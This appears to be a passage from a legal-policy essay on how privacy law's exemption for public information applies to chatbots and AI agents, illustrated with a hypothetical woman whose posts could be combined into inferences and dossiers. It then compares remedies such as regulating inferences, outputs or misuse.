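The *cost* test is whether the effort of finding and combining the facts used to keep people from doing it. It comes from the rap sheet case, and Justice Alito relied on it when he wrote about tracking a car for a month. The test explains how people lost a protection that no statute gave them, but it doesn't show that they deserved that protection. Used alone, it would treat every search engine as harmful.

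*Completeness* is how much of a person's life the combined data covers. Judges used it to protect a month of car trips, and later to reject challenges to license plate cameras. It is the weakest guide of the four because a few facts can do great damage, as Joan's four pages show. The justices who decided this year's geofence case also refused to measure the amount of data.

The *hindsight* criterion is whether somebody could reconstruct the past of a person whom nobody was watching at the time. This was central to the rulings on phone records and on Baltimore's surveillance planes. The criterion also has to allow for newspaper archives, which let anyone look up the past.

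The *revelation* test is whether the combination discloses something that no source states. The court that protected the month of car trips relied on it, as did the European judges who held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. This test matters most because it is the only one that matches the definition of an aggregation harm. But detectives and biographers also draw new conclusions from old facts, so a law based on this test needs limits on whom it covers.

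### Three things a model could do to Joan

Suppose a user turns off web search and asks a chatbot who Joan Petrie is, and it answers from its weights with her employer and her dog's name. A model probably retains nothing about someone this obscure, but if it does, the answer reveals nothing a search engine wouldn't have found in seconds, and all four reasons for the exemption hold. A rule against such answers would also stop a chatbot from telling a supplier whom to contact about payroll. The reasons fail in cases like the councilor's, where an outdated model still gives out an old address after every newspaper has removed it, because the address is no longer public.

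In California and Virginia, Joan would have no rights over this answer. The GDPR and Canadian law would cover it.

Suppose she also posts under her own name on her running club's open message board. In March she mentions stopping twice for water on an easy run. In May she complains of getting up several times a night, and in June she asks for pudding recipes without sugar. Somebody pastes the three comments into a chatbot, which replies that she may have diabetes.

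Three comments give a very incomplete picture of Joan, and a doctor who read them might draw the same inference as the model. But few doctors read old message boards, and Joan has never mentioned an illness. She published only that she was thirsty, slept poorly and liked pudding, so the argument that she has no secret left fails here. The model could also be wrong, since warm weather, a noisy neighbor and a diet would explain the same comments.

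The free-speech argument still protects a friend who wonders aloud whether Joan is ill, but it is weaker for a company that stores the conclusion that she is and uses it to price her insurance. Kennedy suggested this in *Sorrell*, where he cited the federal health privacy law and wrote that a statute allowing disclosure only in a few justified circumstances would be "quite a different case". Such a rule is not much harder to administer than the exemption, since a company knows when it is recording a conclusion about somebody's health.

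European law would treat the diagnosis as health data, and California law would let Joan see it once a company put it in a profile. Colorado's rule on sensitive inferences might not cover it, because she posted all three comments herself. If the person asking was only curious, US privacy law would apply to hardly anyone.

Finally, suppose Joan's manager asks an agent for everything about her, and the dossier says that she is "slowhound". None of the four pages makes that link. The ode on MySpace was different, because the author's own page showed who she was. The agent does in minutes work that might have taken hours, and it can do this for anyone with pages online, going back years.

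Yet the journalistic reason for the exemption is strongest here, because a reporter who suspects a councilor of hiding a business would compile the same kind of dossier. The pages are equally public in both cases, so an exemption that looks only at the source cannot account for differences in who compiles them, about whom and for what purpose.

One American statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does depend on purpose. It governs reports that agencies sell for decisions about credit, insurance and jobs, and *The Great Scrape* notes that it does not exclude publicly available information. It could apply if a company sold Joan's dossier to an employer choosing whom to hire. It probably doesn't cover a manager who prompts an agent himself, because no agency has sold him a report. The GDPR would probably cover him if he was deciding whether to promote Joan.

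| Test | Answer from the weights | Illness inferred from posts | Dossier from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About the same as a search engine | Few people would have read the posts closely | Hours become minutes |
| Completeness | Two facts | Three comments | A few pages, or dozens of facts for a more visible person |
| Hindsight | Only for people the model remembers | Old comments gain a new meaning | Anyone with pages online |
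| Revelation | Nothing new | An illness she never mentioned | Her name behind "slowhound" |
| Do the exemption's reasons hold? | Yes, while the facts remain public | Mostly not, once a company stores or acts on the inference | It depends on who compiles it and why |

### Can rules for the police apply to developers?

Several of these tests come from Fourth Amendment cases, and the Amendment binds only governments. The tests are still relevant to chatbots, even though a developer cannot arrest people based on what it finds, because they describe what a combination of facts does to a person, and that does not depend on who holds it. The rap sheet case interpreted a statute, and courts have also applied similar reasoning to private parties. *The Great Scrape* cites *Nader v. General Motors*, in which the car company had investigated one of its critics and the court held that "overzealous" observation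 of someone in public can violate privacy.

The harder part of the objection concerns free speech. The First Amendment protects developers when a legislature limits what their products may output, but nobody's right to speak is at stake when a court limits what the police may collect. Legislators can borrow the judges' reasoning about harm from those police cases, but they must also satisfy *Sorrell*.

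The comparison with Google's log fails when a model answers from its weights, because the log held a detailed record of Okello Chatrie's movements and the weights contain almost nothing about Joan. An agent with web access is closer to the log, since it can search what people have posted over many years, but the web still records only what somebody chose to publish.

Solove and Hartzog reply that judging each scrape alone is a mistake. They regard scraping as surveillance, which the sociologist David Lyon defined as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" to influence, manage, protect or direct people. This definition fits Clearview but fits a language model's developer less well. Although the developer collects text as systematically as Clearview collects faces, it pays no particular attention to Joan and would lose nothing if her pages were about someone else.

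Another problem is where to draw the line, an objection Orin Kerr raised against the mosaic theory. The Court rejected a time limit for location data for the same reason. The revelation test avoids counting hours or pages, but it still needs a threshold, because almost every sentence about a person implies something. Anyone can infer from the charity's caption that Joan likes dogs. Lawmakers could limit the test to health, religion and similar matters, as Colorado does, but that would miss a stalker's list of where she runs and when her house is empty.

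Hartzog (2019) answers in *The Public Information Fallacy* that the exemption also requires drawing lines, because nobody has settled what "public" means. Everyone agrees that the Super Bowl halftime show is public, but marginal cases are harder to classify. In 2016 Danish researchers released data they had scraped from nearly 70,000 OkCupid dating profiles, including answers about drug use and sexual preferences, and made no attempt to hide who the users were. When critics objected, one researcher replied that the data was already public. Hartzog argues that the label "public" works as a "permission slip", and that lawmakers should instead ask which values and relationships they want to protect.

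He was writing before California's privacy act, which defines the term, took effect. A narrower version of his point still holds, because even a precise definition can give strange results. For example, it could treat what Joan told a friend as publicly available because she forgot to say it was confidential. Xiao adds in *Bad Bots* that people post on social media in an environment of "obscurity and trust", so a page being open to strangers does not show that the writer gave up her interest in it.

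### When the government is the customer

If a police officer asks a commercial agent to profile Joan, the Fourth Amendment applies to the officer but may not help Joan, because anyone can read the four pages and the Court has protected only records that strangers could not open. Agencies can also buy information. Just Security points out that the geofence ruling leaves open whether the government may buy broker data that reveals as much as a warrant would, or more. Even a warrant requirement might not slow an agency down much. On TeachPrivacy, Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes.

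The company that makes a model can refuse some uses, and a dispute this year tested that power. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, while the Pentagon demanded "every lawful use", according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. In February the government labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that officials would probably fight the ruling and that a narrower case was pending in a Washington, D.C., appeals court.

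The ruling protects a company that refuses, but not the people the company was worried about. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the Pentagon may still drop Anthropic and choose another provider. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. A supplier's terms therefore protect the public only if every capable supplier adopts them, and even then an agency could download an open model without any supplier being able to refuse.

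Public-data rules also matter more when a contract permits "every lawful use." If no law restricts assembling open web pages and purchased records into files on citizens, such a contract permits it.

### Four ways to change the law

Lawmakers could narrow the exemption by purpose, so that a search engine or a reporter could use a page but a recruiter compiling a file on someone's health could not. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog propose a strong version, in which companies could scrape personal data only if they first showed that doing so served the public interest. The risk of harm would have to be reasonable, and society would have to benefit at least as much as the scraper. The public would have a voice in the decision, and scraped data would generally keep the usual privacy protections. Solove and Hartzog reject simpler solutions. A ban would help the largest platforms, which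 already hold huge stores of data, and under a consent rule people would click "accept" without knowing what they had agreed to.

Their test would be very hard for a general-purpose chatbot to pass, because it excludes mere conveniences such as efficiency at work, and much of what people do with chatbots is office work. A regulator would also have to decide which uses of information benefit the public, and the Court in *Sorrell* warned against letting a government favor the uses it likes. Vermont lost because it singled out marketing. A law that closed off the records to nearly everyone would have stood a better chance, which pushes legislators toward broader restrictions, even though these are least suitable for the open web. Justice Breyer pointed out in his dissent that regulators often need rules tailored to a purpose. For example, a car dealer who sees customers' credit scores may not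 use credit data to look for new buyers. But in 2002 Kennedy had already questioned a similar ban on using credit reports for targeted marketing.

A less ambitious proposal is to remove scraped data from the exemption, as a California bill would do for information gathered by "automated mass data extraction". Parks argued in the *Michigan Law Review* for reforming California's law to protect public data from scrapers, and discussed the free-speech problem this creates. The bill's wording would cover a developer that copies the whole web, but probably not an agent that opens Joan's four pages.

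The law could instead cover inferences and leave the pages unregulated. Anyone could still read, quote and train on all four pages, but a company that stored, sold or acted on the conclusion that Joan is having fertility treatment would owe her the same duties as if she had told the company herself. California's attorney general and Colorado's regulators have each partly adopted this approach. Free speech is still an obstacle, because Kennedy counted the creation of information as speech, and an inference is new information. Rights to see and correct inferences should be easier to defend than a ban, because they burden speech much less.

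Another option is to regulate outputs by requiring developers to make their models withhold certain answers, however the models arrived at them. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* objects that users can always find prompts that get around filters, and a filter on a commercial chatbot does nothing about downloaded models. Filters could also block a reporter's legitimate question. The address cases suggest that such a law should require notice, since New Jersey's statute, which requires officials to give notice before suing, has done better so far than West Virginia's, which did not. Under a notice rule, though, Joan would have to tell every developer that she is "slowhound" to have the link suppressed.

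Lawmakers could also *keep the exemption and punish misuse*. Chicago Policy Review's *To Protect Privacy Rights on the Internet, Common Law Needs a Reboot* (2021) describes a proposal by a researcher named Sobel to let people sue scrapers who invade their privacy by willfully breaking a website's terms. The proposal would have given users a claim against a company like Clearview, but Joan's running club may have no terms to break, and her manager broke none by reading its results. New Jersey has restricted the sale of sensitive data. Regulators there postponed part of the law's enforcement until spring and agreed to consider complaints that the ban is unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. Punishing misuse restricts speech and research least, but the victim has to discover what happened.

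| Remedy | Answer from the weights | Inferred illness | Dossier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the exemption by purpose | Only if training is not a permitted purpose | Yes, for uses such as insurance | Yes for a recruiter, no for a reporter | Somebody must decide which purposes are acceptable |
| Cover inferences | No | Yes, once a company stores or uses it | Only the conclusions and links in it | Misses answers that nobody stores |
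| Regulate outputs | Yes | Yes, if the filter works | Partly, since an agent may not recognize the task | Downloaded models and free speech |
| Punish misuse | Only if somebody acts on it | Only if somebody acts on it | Only if somebody acts on it | The victim must find out |

Covering inferences would help Joan the most while restricting everyone else's speech the least. It restricts only conclusions that she never published, which are the ones the revelation test identifies. The statute should state expressly that linking a pseudonym to a name counts as an inference, since the California opinion leaves this unclear, and that inferences are covered even if every source was public. It should bind companies, not individuals, so that friends and biographers can still draw conclusions.

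That limit would also not cover her manager if he asks a chatbot on his own phone and keeps no record. A law against misuse could apply to him if he then passes her over for promotion because of her treatment, but Joan would have to prove what he knew. If he never mentions it to anyone, she will probably assume the other candidate was better.
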